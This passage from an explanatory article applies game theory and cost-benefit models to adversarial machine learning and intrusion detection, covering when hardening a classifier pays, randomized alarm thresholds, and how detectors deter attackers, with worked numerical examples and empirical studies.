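Here r is the share of all inputs that are manipulated, a is the model's accuracy on the other inputs (its clean accuracy), and b is its accuracy on manipulated ones. Suppose hardening lowers a by Δa and raises b by Δb. It pays when the gain on manipulated inputs exceeds the loss on the rest, so that rΔb > (1 − r)Δa. Solving for r gives the crossover:

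$$r > \frac{\Delta a}{\Delta a + \Delta b}$$

One example uses results that Madry and colleagues published on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images. Hardening cut accuracy on unmanipulated images from 95.2% to 87.3%, a loss of 7.9 percentage points, and raised overall accuracy only if more than about 17% of inputs were manipulated. That threshold implies that hardening raised accuracy on manipulated images by about 39 points. The figures describe image models from 2017, so the 17% threshold is a historical illustration and not a guide to current detectors. With another set of published results, light hardening was worthwhile when more than about 10% of inputs were manipulated, and a stronger version was the best choice only above about 30%.

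The attacker in this game manipulates inputs whenever the chance of success exceeds

$$\mu = \frac{O + L}{G + L}$$

where O is the cost of an attempt, L the loss from a failed one and G the gain from a successful one. If an attempt costs 10 dollars, success earns 1,000 and failure carries no penalty, the attacker needs only a 1% chance. Hardening that cuts the success rate from 60% to 10% would not change the attacker's choice. Samsinger and colleagues therefore expect attackers to manipulate every input they can, so that r is simply the share of inputs that attackers control. They suggest that this may be as low as 1%, in which case the defender would do better with the ordinary model. Both players might choose at random if μ lay between the success rates against the two models, but Samsinger and colleagues doubt that this matters much in practice.

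Their advice assumes that every error costs the same. Suppose instead that a missed attack costs k times as much as a false alarm, that errors on manipulated inputs are missed attacks, and that errors on the rest are false alarms. The crossover becomes

$$r > \frac{\Delta a}{\Delta a + k\,\Delta b}$$

With k = 100, the crossover in the image example falls from 17% to about 0.2%. A defender who expected 1% of inputs to be manipulated would now harden the model.

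Even that may not be enough when attacks are very rare. In the daily example, a missed attack costs about 500 times as much as a false alarm, which puts the crossover at 0.04%. Attacks are only 0.01% of events. If every attacker evaded, hardening with these effects would catch about 39 more attacks a day and save 385,000 dollars, but it would also raise 79,000 more false alarms, which would cost 1.6 million dollars to investigate.

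The defender can avoid those false alarms by adjusting the hardened detector's threshold until the false alarm rate is back where it was. The detector then misses more plain attacks. Both kinds of error are now missed attacks, so it is reasonable to count them equally and apply the original formula, with r as the share of attackers who evade. The next table applies it to the detectors of Li and colleagues, assuming that each version's evasion rate holds for all the malware it detects.

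| Training, tested against the same attack | Detection of plain attacks, before and after | Detection of evasive attacks, before and after | Share of evaders above which hardening pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small PGD changes | 70.3%, 66.6% | 0%, 64.5% | 5% |
| Large PGD changes | 70.3%, 57.5% | 0%, 50.5% | 20% |
| MalGuise, new malware | 70.3%, 70.0% | 61.2%, 66.4% | 5% |
| MalGuise, new and old malware | 70.3%, 31.3% | 61.2%, 30.3% | Never |

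The third figure is very uncertain, because a 0.3-point difference in detecting plain attacks is far smaller than the month-to-month variation. All four figures also depend on the assumption that evaders use the attack the defender prepared for. If only half did, and hardening made no difference to the rest, the first crossover would double to about 10%.

### Cheap attacks and hidden systems

Merkle, Samsinger and colleagues (2024), in *On the Economics of Adversarial Machine Learning*, used measured costs in an extended version of the game. They tested three model designs, two training methods and four attacks in many variations, producing 300 data points, each with accuracy, robustness and both sides' computing costs.

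Research has found that attackers can do well with cheap attacks that researchers had dismissed as irrelevant in practice. One example is a universal perturbation, a change that the attacker works out once and applies to every input. Suppose a successful attack earns $2. An attack that costs $1 and works 90% of the time makes an average profit of 80 cents per attempt, while one that costs 1 cent and works half the time makes 99 cents. A defender who hardens a detector only against the strongest known attack may be preparing for one that few attackers will use.

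Merkle and colleagues also concluded that a rational defender would hide as much of the system as possible. Hiding it doesn't reduce clean accuracy, and it forces attackers to work with substitutes for it. The standard objection comes from cryptography, where engineers design systems to stay secure even if everything except the key is public. Replacing a leaked detector may take months, rather than the moments it takes to replace a leaked key.

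Experiments by McFadden and colleagues suggest that keeping a detector's design secret slows attackers more than it stops them. The attacker saw only the detector's verdicts and could submit each file up to 20 times. Using a substitute model that matched the target in type and features, the attack got 96.6% of the malware through after an average of 3.6 submissions. With a substitute that differed in type, features and training period, it still got 73.0% through, after an average of 8.5.

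Secrecy can also end suddenly. In the standard system that Ponte and colleagues tested, signatures stopped about 75% of evasive files when the attacker did not know them and about 25% when the attacker did. If a company replaced its signatures once a year and attackers extracted them from a customer's computer after two months, the signatures would stop an average of 33% of evasive files over the year. A defender who keeps the details private should still decide whether to harden the detector based on how well it would do once attackers knew them.

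## Setting the alarm threshold against an attacker who adapts

Attackers usually learn, eventually, roughly what a detector flags. A defender can plan for this by choosing the rule that does best once attackers have responded to it. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) was an early attempt at this, modeling a spam filter and a spammer that each respond once.

### One response each

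The filter was a naive Bayes model, which adds up the evidence from each word as if the words were independent. The spammer knew exactly how the filter worked, gained 20 units from each message that passed, and lost one unit for each added word, so adding up to about 20 words to a message was worthwhile. The filter missed 94 of the collection's 481 spam messages before the spammer added words and all 481 afterwards.

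Dalvi and colleagues then built a filter to account for the added words. For each incoming message, it finds all the spam that a spammer would have disguised as exactly that message, and counts the combined probability of that spam as evidence against the message. The new filter missed 93 spam messages, and false alarms fell from two to none among 2,412 legitimate messages. When the spammer replaced words with synonyms instead, the old filter missed 408 spam messages and the new one 164.

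These results aren't a Nash equilibrium, because the spammer has not yet responded to the new filter and would gain by doing so. The new filter is designed for spammers who disguise any message the old filter would flag, whenever they can do so easily. If such a message arrives undisguised, the new filter calculates a zero probability that it is spam and lets it through. Spammers can therefore beat the new filter by going back to plain spam.

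Dalvi and colleagues also simulated many rounds, and the filter's performance kept alternating between two levels. The spammer added words that the current filter associated with legitimate mail. The next filter learned to discount those words, so the spammer dropped them, and the filter after that counted them as signs of legitimate mail again. Dalvi and colleagues left open whether such games have equilibria in general.

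### Committing to a filter

The defender can end the cycle by moving first and assuming that the spammer will see the filter. In *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, Brückner and Scheffer (2011) choose the weights that minimise the filter's errors once the spammer has responded with the best changes to the messages. They argue that playing a Nash equilibrium is risky if the spammer can probe the filter, doesn't behave as the equilibrium predicts, or could be playing a different equilibrium.

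They tested the idea on four collections of email, training on old messages and testing on later ones. Their most successful version did significantly better than ordinary logistic regression in 57 comparisons and worse in five. Against an earlier filter that assumed simultaneous moves, it did better in 16 comparisons and worse in 14. Allowing for an opponent clearly helped, but the order of moves made little difference. The test is limited because the senders of those emails were responding to the filters of their day, not the ones under test.

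That defender still commits to a single fixed filter. Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, let the defender switch at random between two given models. Against an attacker who tailors an attack to one of them, the defender should use each half the time, even if one is more accurate. Against indiscriminate attacks, the defender should usually use the more accurate model. Randomising helps little if the models are similar, since a tailored attack then tends to beat both. If each model is wrong on 5% of inputs, they can disagree on at most 10%, so a tailored attack still succeeds at least 95% of the time.

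### A game over every possible rule

Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, let the defender choose any rule that sorts patterns of behaviour into flagged and unflagged, or any random mixture of such rules. A pattern might be the number of times a user accesses a valuable server.

A user is an attacker with probability p. Normal users show each pattern v with a fixed frequency P(v), which both players know. The attacker chooses a pattern, earns its reward R(v), and pays a cost c_d if the defender flags it:

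$$U_A = R(v) - c_d \cdot \mathbf{1}[v \text{ is flagged}]$$

The attacker keeps the reward even when caught. The detection cost stands for future profits that the attacker loses by being exposed. The defender loses whatever the attacker gains, and also pays c_fa for each false alarm:

$$U_D = -U_A - \frac{1-p}{p}\, c_{fa}\, F$$

where F is the share of normal users that the defender flags. Dritsoula and colleagues scale this payoff so that it is measured per attacker, and (1 − p)/p is the number of normal users for each attacker. Multiplying by p gives the payoff per user.

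Suppose there are three attacks, with rewards of 1, 2 and 3. Normal users show the same three patterns with frequencies of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Detection costs the attacker 4, and a false alarm costs the defender 2. One user in five is an attacker, so there are four normal users per attacker, and flagging all of them would cost the defender 8 per attacker. The table gives the attacker's payoff first and the defender's second.

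| Rule | Attack worth 1 | Attack worth 2 | Attack worth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nothing | 1, −1 | 2, −2 | 3, −3 |
| Flag only pattern 3 | 1, −1.8 | 2, −2.8 | −1, 0.2 |
| Flag patterns 2 and 3 | 1, −4.2 | −2, −1.2 | −1, −2.2 |
| Flag everything | −3, −5 | −2, −6 | −1, −7 |

No fixed rule in the table is stable. If the defender flags nothing, the attacker uses attack 3. The defender's best response is to flag pattern 3, so the attacker switches to attack 2. The defender then flags patterns 2 and 3, and the attacker switches to attack 1. Normal users show pattern 1 so often that flagging it would cost more than it saved, so the defender goes back to flagging nothing, and the cycle starts again.

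If the defender had to commit to one rule that the attacker could see, they would flag only pattern 3. The attacker would then use attack 2, and the defender would get −2.8, barely better than the −3 from having no detector.

### Mixing over thresholds

In equilibrium, the defender flags pattern 1 never, pattern 2 a quarter of the time and pattern 3 half the time. The attacker's expected payoffs are then

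$$1 - 4(0) = 1, \qquad 2 - 4(0.25) = 1, \qquad 3 - 4(0.5) = 1$$

so the attacker is indifferent among all three. The extra reward from a more profitable attack exactly covers the extra risk. In general, the probability of flagging rises from one pattern to the next by the increase in reward divided by the detection cost, here 1/4.

The attacker uses the three attacks with probabilities 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, for an average reward of 2, so a defender who flags nothing gets −2. By flagging pattern 3, the defender gains 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 from catching attacks and loses 8 × 0.1 = 0.8 to false alarms. Flagging pattern 2 as well gains another 4 × 0.6 = 2.4 and loses another 8 × 0.3 = 2.4. All three rules give the defender −2, so the defender is willing to mix them. Flagging everything would yield −6, so the defender never does that.

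The detector thus lowers the attacker's payoff from 3 to 1 and raises the defender's from −3 to −2. The defender's loss per user falls from 0.6 to 0.4.

The defender can produce these probabilities by randomizing among thresholds on the attacker's reward. Half the time it flags nothing, a quarter of the time it flags only pattern 3, and a quarter of the time it flags patterns 2 and 3. Dritsoula and colleagues prove that such mixtures are always enough. Both players' payoffs depend on the defender's strategy only through the probability of flagging each pattern. In equilibrium, that probability never falls as the reward rises. If it did, attackers would switch to the more rewarding pattern and the defender would want to flag it more. A mixture of thresholds can produce any set of probabilities with this property. With 100 patterns that all have different rewards, the defender needs to consider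 only 101 threshold rules out of 2¹⁰⁰ possible rules.

This threshold applies to reward, so it accounts for which attacks attackers would want to use next, whereas the usual threshold applies to a score for how closely an event resembles past attacks. In the example, attackers who had never faced a detector would all have used attack 3, so a model trained on their attacks would flag pattern 3 and miss the switch to attack 2.

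The mixture also changes with the cost of false alarms, but the attacker's payoff changes only when that cost crosses certain values. In the example, the payoff stays at 1 for any false alarm cost between 1 and 2.5, then jumps to 2. It jumps to 3 when the cost passes 10 and flagging anything is no longer worthwhile. Dritsoula and colleagues found the same stepwise pattern in a larger example with 101 levels of attack.

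### Why attackers copy normal users

The attacker uses attacks 2 and 3 in a ratio of three to one, the same ratio in which normal users show those patterns. Whenever the defender flags a pattern some of the time but not always, the attacker's probability of using it must be

$$\alpha(v) = \frac{1-p}{p}\,\frac{c_{fa}}{c_d}\,P(v)$$

which here is twice the normal frequency. If the attacker used the pattern more often, flagging it would save more than it cost, and the defender would always do so. If the attacker used it less often, the defender would never flag it, and the attacker would want to use it more. Attack 1 gets whatever probability is left over.

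Mimicry as an evasion technique makes a single attack look harmless. Here the attacker instead copies how often normal users show each of the more rewarding patterns. Exactly a third of the users who show pattern 2 or 3 are attackers. At that proportion the defender breaks even, because two false alarms that lose 2 each cancel one catch worth 4. Better statistics on past events would not help the defender, since the attacker has already adjusted the odds.

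All of this detector's value comes from making attackers settle for less. It catches 25% of attacks and flags 12.5% of normal users. The catches save 1 per attacker and the false alarms cost 1, so the formula for attackers who do not adapt gives the detector a value of zero. But if the defender switched it off, attackers would return to attack 3 and the defender would lose 3 instead of 2. The attackers here cannot give up entirely, though some might if they had that option and the detection rate were high enough.

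The detector has this effect only if attackers must give something up to look normal. Suppose all three patterns gave the attacker a reward of 3. The attacker could then copy normal users exactly. Every pattern would contain one attacker for every four normal users, and flagging any pattern would lose money, so the detector would be worth nothing. Detectors of AI-written text and detectors that examine the functions a program imports come close to this case.

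### What a new sensor is worth

A defender can use the same game to work out how much extra information is worth. In an experiment by Dritsoula and colleagues, the defender counts how often each user accesses a valuable server, from zero to two times, and considers also measuring the share of the user's connections to other machines that fail. Attackers who search a network for weak points tend to have many failures. An attacker can keep the failures low, but then finds fewer targets and gains 2 from the search instead of 4.1. Each access to the valuable server adds 1 to the attacker's gain. The penalties for detection and for a false alarm are both 1, and a fifth of users are attackers.

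Dritsoula and colleagues compare four situations. The payoffs below come from solving the game with their parameters, assuming that the two measurements are independent among normal users.

| Situation | Defender's payoff per attacker |
|---|---|
| The defender has only the first measurement | −5.46 |
| The defender adds the second without the attacker knowing | −4.87 |
| The attacker finds out, and the defender keeps the same rule | −5.51 |
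| Both know, and both have adjusted | −5.17 |

Before the purchase, attackers have several equally good strategies. The second and third rows assume the one most favourable to a secret sensor, in which attackers access the server twice 36% of the time and once otherwise.

The sensor is worth 0.59 per attacker while it is secret. Once both sides have adjusted, it is worth 0.29 per attacker, or about 0.06 per user. A defender who fails to adjust after the secret gets out does slightly worse than before buying the sensor, because the rule still flags normal users to catch a kind of attack that attackers no longer use. If the sensor costs 0.4 per attacker, it pays for itself only if it stays secret for at least 37% of its working life, even if the defender adjusts immediately afterward.

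The sensor's lasting benefit is fewer false alarms, not more attackers caught. It lets the defender flag only users who access the server twice and also have many failed connections, which cuts the false alarm rate from 9% to 1.8%. The attackers' payoff is 5.1 both before the purchase and after everyone has adjusted. A buyer who judged the sensor by how much it raised the detection rate would therefore be using the wrong measure.

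In this experiment, the defender can flag such users every time without disturbing the equilibrium, because the attacker's gain from a second access exactly equals the loss from being detected. Randomising matters when flagging one pattern every time would drive attackers to another, as in the three-attack example.

### If a caught attacker gets nothing

Dritsoula and colleagues say the assumption that attackers keep the reward when caught fits cases such as fake news and malicious apps, which earn money before anyone removes them. They concede that it does not fit a spam filter, which stops the user from seeing the message. Roussillon and Loiseau (2021), in *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty*, call the assumption unreasonable for bank fraud. They let the attacker's payoffs when caught and when not caught be any two functions of the pattern, and find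 that the defender still has to randomise.

Suppose that in the three-attack example a caught attacker gains nothing and faces no further penalty, like a fraudster whose payment the bank blocks. The defender now flags only pattern 3, and does so a third of the time. The attacker uses attack 2 with probability 0.73 and attack 3 with probability 0.27, and earns 2 on average from either. The defender's average payoff is −2.27.

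So the detector is worth 0.73 per attacker instead of 1, even though it now stops the attacks it catches. Its value is lower because a caught attacker loses only the reward, which is at most 3, instead of 4. The attacker also no longer copies normal users in exact proportion. Catching a more rewarding attack now saves the defender more, so the attacker has to use such attacks less often, relative to normal users, to keep the defender indifferent.

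Yasodharan and Loiseau's *Nonzero-sum Adversarial Hypothesis Testing Games* also studies an attacker who gains only by escaping detection. The defender sees a series of events from each user before deciding. In equilibrium the attacker still randomises, but the defender has to do so only when the evidence is exactly balanced. The defender's errors shrink exponentially as the series gets longer, provided the attacker cannot behave exactly like a normal user. Whether that condition holds again depends on what attackers must give up to look normal.

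### If the players misjudge each other

The equilibrium also assumes that each side knows the other's payoffs. Lowd and Meek had already called it unrealistic to assume that attackers know the classifier perfectly, and defenders are unlikely to know exactly what attackers want.

The defender needs less of this knowledge than the attacker does. With the equilibrium mixture, the defender gets −2 whichever of the three attacks the attacker uses. Suppose attackers lose only 2 when caught, while each catch still saves the defender 4. Attackers would then always use attack 3, and the defender would still get −2. Misjudging its own losses hurts the defender more. If each catch saved the defender only 2 and attackers used attack 3, the defender would get −3, no better than with no detector.

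Roussillon and Loiseau consider several types of attacker, and the defender knows only how likely each type is. The best strategy still uses random thresholds, and the number of values the defender must estimate does not grow with the number of patterns. The defender can learn those values from labelled examples without first estimating how often normal users show each pattern.

A guarantee against every attacker can be wasteful if many of them do not adapt. Suppose some attackers always use attack 3, perhaps because they run someone else's script. If they make up more than 20% of attackers, the defender should flag pattern 3 every time, while still flagging pattern 2 a quarter of the time to restrain the others. Above 40%, the defender should stop flagging pattern 2, which makes the best rule a fixed one. Dritsoula and colleagues suggest that a defender could first find the attackers who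 follow a consistent pattern, then use the random thresholds on the rest.

### Can an operator randomise alarms?

Roussillon and Loiseau show that the operator needs only one random number between 0 and 1. The operator flags an event if its probability of being flagged is at least that number. In the original three-attack example, a draw of 0.4 would flag pattern 3 but not pattern 2.

When a defender randomizes, the attacker may know the probabilities but must not see the outcome. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a defender has one perfect sensor and two routes to guard. An attack on the unguarded route gains the attacker 3, and the defender loses 1. An attack on the guarded route gains the defender 1, and the attacker loses 1. If the attacker can see where the sensor is, he attacks only the other route,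 and the defender gets −1. If he knows only that the sensor is equally likely to be on either route, he attacks both, and the defender gets 0.

In the three-attack example, an attacker who could see each draw would choose the best attack against the rule in force, and the defender would average −3.25, which is worse than having no detector. An operator who drew a new threshold every morning would risk this, because attackers could send a few test messages early in the day to learn the threshold. Drawing a new threshold for each event avoids the problem because a leaked draw would not apply to the next event.

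But a new draw for each event lets attackers try again. If an attack has an even chance of passing and a blocked attempt has no consequences, the attacker needs two attempts on average. The equilibrium depends on every detection hurting the attacker, for example because the operator closes the account or cancels the card. If detection doesn't hurt the attacker, the operator could keep one draw per account, so that repeating an attack doesn't help. An attacker with many accounts could still get around this, and one who can easily test an account could learn its draw.

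Operators may also find random leniency hard to defend. A bank that let a fraudulent payment through would have to tell the customer that it would have blocked the same payment on a different random draw. Randomising which alarms to investigate is easier to justify, because a team that can open only half its alarms has to leave the rest unopened anyway. It can choose which to open at random, with higher probabilities for events that would do more damage if they were attacks.

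## How a detector gains value by deterring attacks

The attackers in the threshold games could switch to a different attack, but they could not give up. When attackers can give up, a detector may be worth much more than the attacks it catches, or its value may be negative. Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan (2002), in *Assessing the Value of Detective Control in IT Security*, built a model that shows when each happens, and they developed it further in *The Value of Intrusion Detection Systems in Information Technology Security Architecture* (2005).

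### Users, alarms and investigations

In the model, a firm has many users of its computer system, including outsiders logged in with someone else's account. Each user decides whether to attack, for example by copying records they have no right to see. The detector raises alarms about some users but does not block them. The firm then chooses which users to investigate, which means going through their log files by hand. It can investigate users with an alarm, users without one, or a random share of either group.

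An attacker gains from an attack but incurs a penalty, such as a fine or the loss of a job, if the firm catches them. The firm suffers damage from every attack and recovers part of it if an investigation finds the attacker. Both sides know these amounts, the detection rate and the false alarm rate. As in the inspection game, neither side sees the other's choice before acting.

### The critical detection rate

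Suppose the firm investigates every alarm and nobody else. The attacker then faces investigation with a probability equal to the detection rate, so an attack earns on average

$$\text{gain} - \text{detection rate} \times \text{expected penalty when investigated}$$

The expected penalty when investigated is the penalty multiplied by the chance that an investigation finds the attacker. Attacking stops being profitable when the detection rate reaches the critical rate:

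$$\text{critical detection rate} = \frac{\text{gain}}{\text{expected penalty when investigated}}$$

With a gain of 7, a penalty of 10 and investigations that always succeed, the critical rate is 0.7. If investigations found only 80% of attackers, the expected penalty would be 8 and the critical rate would be 0.875.

Cavusoglu and Cavusoglu (2007), in *Assessing the Value of Network Security Technologies*, prove that a detector with fixed settings has positive value only if its detection rate is at least a critical rate. At or above this rate, the firm can deter attacks by investigating only alarms. Below it, attacking is worthwhile even if the firm investigates every alarm.

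### A worked example

The example below applies their formulas to invented numbers. An attacker gains 7 from an attack, does damage of 20, and faces a penalty of 10 if caught. An investigation costs 1, always finds the attacker and recovers half the damage. The false alarm rate is 10%, and any user might attack if doing so were profitable.

Without a detector, the firm can't tell users apart. Investigating an attacker recovers 10, so an investigation is worth its cost if the user is more than 10% likely to be an attacker. Both sides must be indifferent in equilibrium, so exactly 10% of users attack. The firm investigates 70% of users at random, which makes the average payoff from attacking 7 − 0.7 × 10 = 0. Since the firm is indifferent, it loses the same amount as if it investigated nobody: 0.10 × 20 = 2.0 per user.

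Now the firm installs a detector with a detection rate of 90%, well above the critical rate. It needs to investigate only alarms, and doing so breaks even when 10% of the users with alarms are attackers. If a is the share of all users who attack, then

$$\frac{0.9a}{0.9a + 0.1(1-a)} = 0.1, \qquad a = \frac{0.01}{0.82} \approx 0.012$$

The firm investigates seven of every nine alarms, so attackers again have a 70% chance of being caught. Its loss is 0.012 × 20, or 0.24 per user.

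Then attackers learn to evade the detector, and its detection rate falls to 60%. Investigating every alarm leaves them an average profit of 7 − 0.6 × 10 = 1. To remove that profit, the firm must also investigate a quarter of the users without alarms, which raises the chance of catching an attacker to 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 70%. It is willing to do so only if 10% of the users without alarms are attackers:

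$$\frac{0.4a}{0.4a + 0.9(1-a)} = 0.1, \qquad a = \frac{0.09}{0.45} = 0.20$$

The firm now loses 3.0 per user, the same as if it investigated everyone. Investigating everyone would cost 1 per user and leave half the damage, which is 0.20 × 10 = 2.0 per user.

| | No detector | 90% detection | 60% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users who attack | 10% | 1.2% | 20% |
| Users the firm investigates | 70% | 8.5% | 40% |
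| Attackers the firm catches | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Loss per user | 2.0 | 0.24 | 3.0 |

The detector saves the firm 1.76 per user when it works well, but once attackers evade it, the firm is worse off by 1.0 than if it had never bought the detector.

The same share of attackers is caught in all three cases, because that share has to make attacking exactly break even. *The Value of Intrusion Detection Systems in Information Technology Security Architecture* therefore attributes a detector's positive value to deterrence rather than to improved detection. Cavusoglu and Cavusoglu separate the effect of better targeting from that of deterrence by first holding the number of attackers fixed. In the example, the 90% detector saves 0.56 by directing investigations to the right users and 1.20 by reducing attacks, so better targeting provides about a third of the value. The 60% detector saves 0.34 through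 better targeting, but the additional attacks cost 1.34.

### Why a weak detector leads to more attacks

The absence of an alarm is some evidence that a user is honest. With the 60% detector, if 10% of users attacked as before, only 4.7% of those without alarms would be attackers, so the firm would stop investigating that group. An attacker would then have a 40% chance of avoiding an alarm and going unchecked, which is enough to make attacking profitable. More users would attack, until there were enough attackers among those without alarms for the firm to start checking them again.

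This happens only if users know about the detector. If the firm installed the 60% detector in secret, users would keep attacking at the old rate of 10%. The firm could investigate only the alarms, and its loss would fall from 2.0 to 1.55. The loss would rise to 3.0 once users found out and responded.

Among detectors below the critical rate, the better ones do more harm, because the absence of a flag is more reassuring. A detection rate of 50% gives a loss of 2.67, and 69% gives 3.44. At 70% the loss drops to 0.31, and raising the rate to 90% reduces it by only another 0.07. A small amount of evasion can therefore destroy nearly all of a detector's value if its detection rate was just above the critical one. The drop is abrupt because all users have the same gain and penalty. If these varied between users, the critical rate would too, and the loss would change more gradually.

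The harm also depends on the firm being unable to commit to an investigation policy. A firm that could bind itself to investigate a random 70% of users would deter every attack, at a cost of 0.7 per user. With the 60% detector, it could do the same by investigating every alarm and a quarter of the other users, which would cost only 0.325 per user when nobody attacks, so even this weak detector would be worth having. But once nobody attacked, the firm would want to skip investigations, like the tax office with its audits, so it would need something like an outside auditor with a fixed quota to hold it to the policy.

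Whether a weak detector does harm also depends on how many users are potential attackers. In the 2002 version of the model, only some users are dishonest and the rest never attack. Suppose 5% are dishonest. Without a detector, the firm would never investigate, because a random user is too unlikely to be an attacker. All the dishonest users would therefore already be attacking, and a weak detector could not make them attack more. In the example, the 60% detector does harm only if more than about 13% of users would attack given the chance. That may be plausible for padded expense claims or cheating in online games, but much less so for bank staff stealing records.

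### Setting the detector at the critical rate

However, the 2005 paper adds that a firm never gets negative value from a detector it configures optimally. One reason is that the firm could always set the threshold so low that every user raises an alarm, which is the same as having no detector. Cavusoglu and Cavusoglu find that the best setting has a detection rate equal to the critical rate. A lower rate would not deter attackers, and a higher one would mostly add false alarms.

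Raising the detection rate means moving along the ROC curve, which Cavusoglu and Cavusoglu assume has the form

$$\text{detection rate} = (\text{false alarm rate})^{\,r}$$

where r lies between 0 and 1 and is lower for better detectors. The weakened detector in the example, with rates of 60% and 10%, has an r of about 0.22. Raising its detection rate to 70% would double the false alarm rate to 20%. The firm would also have to investigate every alarm, or about 22% of all users, compared with 8.5% before the evasion. Its loss would fall from 3.0 to 0.62, so the detector would be worth having again.

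The firm must also know the critical rate, which requires estimating what attackers gain and fear and how often the detector catches evasive attacks, even though the firm doesn't see the ones that get through. Falling short of the critical rate increases the firm's loss much more than exceeding it does. If the firm aims for 70% and gets 69%, its loss is 3.23. If it aims for 75% and gets it, its loss is 0.78. The extra margin adds only 0.16 to the loss compared with reaching exactly 70%, so it is worthwhile if the chance of falling short is more than about 6%.

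Attackers may respond to the lower threshold by evading more thoroughly. If their attacks looked exactly like honest use, the detector would be worth nothing, as in the threshold games, and the firm's loss would return to 2.0.

Cavusoglu and Cavusoglu also study firms that have a firewall, which blocks suspicious outsiders before they get in. The firewall deters nobody in their model, because blocked outsiders face no penalty. They show that a firewall and a detector can do worse together than one of them alone, even if each is valuable separately. Once the detector deters attacks, letting outsiders in becomes safer, and a strict firewall mainly turns away legitimate ones. In their numerical example, the best firewall setting without a detector blocks 55% of illegitimate outsiders and 13% of legitimate ones. With a detector, the best setting blocks 49% and 9.5%, respectively.

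### When punishment is unlikely

All this deterrence comes from the penalty. In *Optimal Design of Information Technology Security Architecture*, Cavusoglu, Raghunathan and Mishra (2002) say that the value of any security control depends critically on the legal framework for punishment. Cavusoglu and Cavusoglu warn that if penalties are hard to enforce, a detector may be worth less in practice than in their model.

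Few reported cybercrimes lead to prosecution, which weakens deterrence. The UK had 17,900 reported cases of computer hacking in 2018 and 65 prosecutions, or one for every 275 reports, according to City AM's *Less than one per cent of cyber crimes lead to prosecution*. If that were also the chance that a detected attack led to a penalty, the penalty would have to be at least 275 times the gain to deter anyone, even with a perfect detector. The ratio is rough, since one defendant may be responsible for many reports. For the US, the World Economic Forum (2019) put the chance of successful investigation and prosecution at 0.05% for a cyberattack, compared with 46% for a violent crime. These figures are several years old, but TechTarget's *The prosecution gap* still describes enforcement as thin, in a year when reported US losses to internet crime had reached $20.87 billion.

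Attackers abroad sometimes go to prison. In September 2026, a US court sentenced a Ukrainian for working with a group that had targeted more than 1,000 victims (Ahmed, 2026, *Ukrainian Conti Ransomware Member Gets 4 Years in US Prison*). But it is relatively rare for Russian hackers to be arrested outside Russia (Eckel, *An Alleged Russian FSB Hacker Traveled To Thailand*), and the suspect in Eckel's article appears to have been careless.

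If the gain exceeds the expected penalty, the critical rate is above 100%, so no detector can reach it. In the 2002 model, every dishonest user then attacks whatever the firm does. The firm can still use the detector to choose whom to investigate. But the detector does not affect the firm's decisions if it would investigate everyone anyway, or if even an alarm would not justify the cost of an investigation.

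The next table shows the firm's loss per user if 5% of users are dishonest and the other numbers are as before.

| | Penalty of 10 | No effective penalty |
|---|---|---|
| No detector | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 90% detection | 0.24 | 0.69 |
| 60% detection | 0.83 | 0.83 |

Without penalties, the 90% detector is worth 0.31 per user instead of 0.76. The weak detector is worth the same with or without penalties because it deters nobody in either case. The value formula for attackers who do not adapt describes this situation, in which there is no deterrence to lose, so lost deterrence cannot make the detector's value negative.

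A detector can deter attackers the courts can't reach if it stops attacks before the attacker profits. The attacker then gains nothing and loses whatever the attempt cost. If a successful attack brings in 7 and each attempt costs 1, attacking stops being profitable when the detector blocks more than six in seven attempts, or about 86%. If automation reduces the cost of an attempt to 0.01, the detector has to block more than 99.8%. Anything that makes failure more expensive, such as closing accounts or exposing an evasion method that took months to develop, lowers the detection rate the defender needs.

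The model fits insiders better, because an employer knows who they are and can dismiss them. *User Awareness of Security Countermeasures and Its Impact on Information Systems Misuse* cites industry statistics in which 50% to 75% of security incidents started inside the organisation.

### Evidence on whether detection deters

The best test of deterrence would vary a detector's detection rate and count the attacks that followed. In the closest experiments, researchers instead told intruders that someone was watching them. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department service that rates crime prevention programmes, reviewed three randomised trials at US universities. Researchers set up decoy computers, let intruders break in, and showed some of them a banner saying that the system recorded their activity. In two of the trials, the banner also threatened legal penalties.

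| Trial | Decoy computers | Recorded intrusions | Effect of the banner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maimon and others, 2014 | 86 | 971 | Shorter intrusions, but no fewer of them and no more immediate exits |
| Wilson and others, 2015 | 660 | 2,942 | No significant effect on entering commands or coming back |
| Testa and others, 2017 | 502 | 553 | No significant effect on exploring the system or changing file permissions |

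CrimeSolutions rates the banners ineffective. The model predicts this result for intruders who expect no punishment, but it could also occur if intruders never read the banner or gave no thought to risk. The trials also started after the break-in, so they cannot show whether a known detector would have kept intruders away. However, the shorter intrusions in the first trial suggest that some intruders reacted to the risk by limiting their exposure without giving up.

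Studies of law enforcement better support the idea that attackers respond to penalties. *Cybercrime deterrence and international legislation* (Hui, Kim and Wang, 2017) examined denial-of-service attacks, which flood a server with traffic, in 106 countries between 2004 and 2008. Enforcing the Convention on Cybercrime, an international treaty, reduced attacks by at least 11.8%. The study found no similar effect in enforcing countries that had opted out of the treaty's provisions on international cooperation. This is consistent with penalties deterring attacks only if they can reach attackers abroad, although the study measured changes in law, not detection.

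Police have also targeted websites that sell such attacks, often to teenagers for a few dollars a month. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, studied an international operation that seized 49 of these sites' domains in December 2022 and 13 more in May 2023. The first wave cut the global volume of attacks by 20% to 40% for about six weeks at most, and the second had little effect. Over half of the sites seized in the first wave returned, within a median of one day, but their new addresses drew 80% to 90% less traffic. Discussions on underground forums suggested that users felt less safe and that some operators had left the business. Because the operation both removed suppliers and frightened customers, the fall in attacks does not show how much deterrence achieved on its own.

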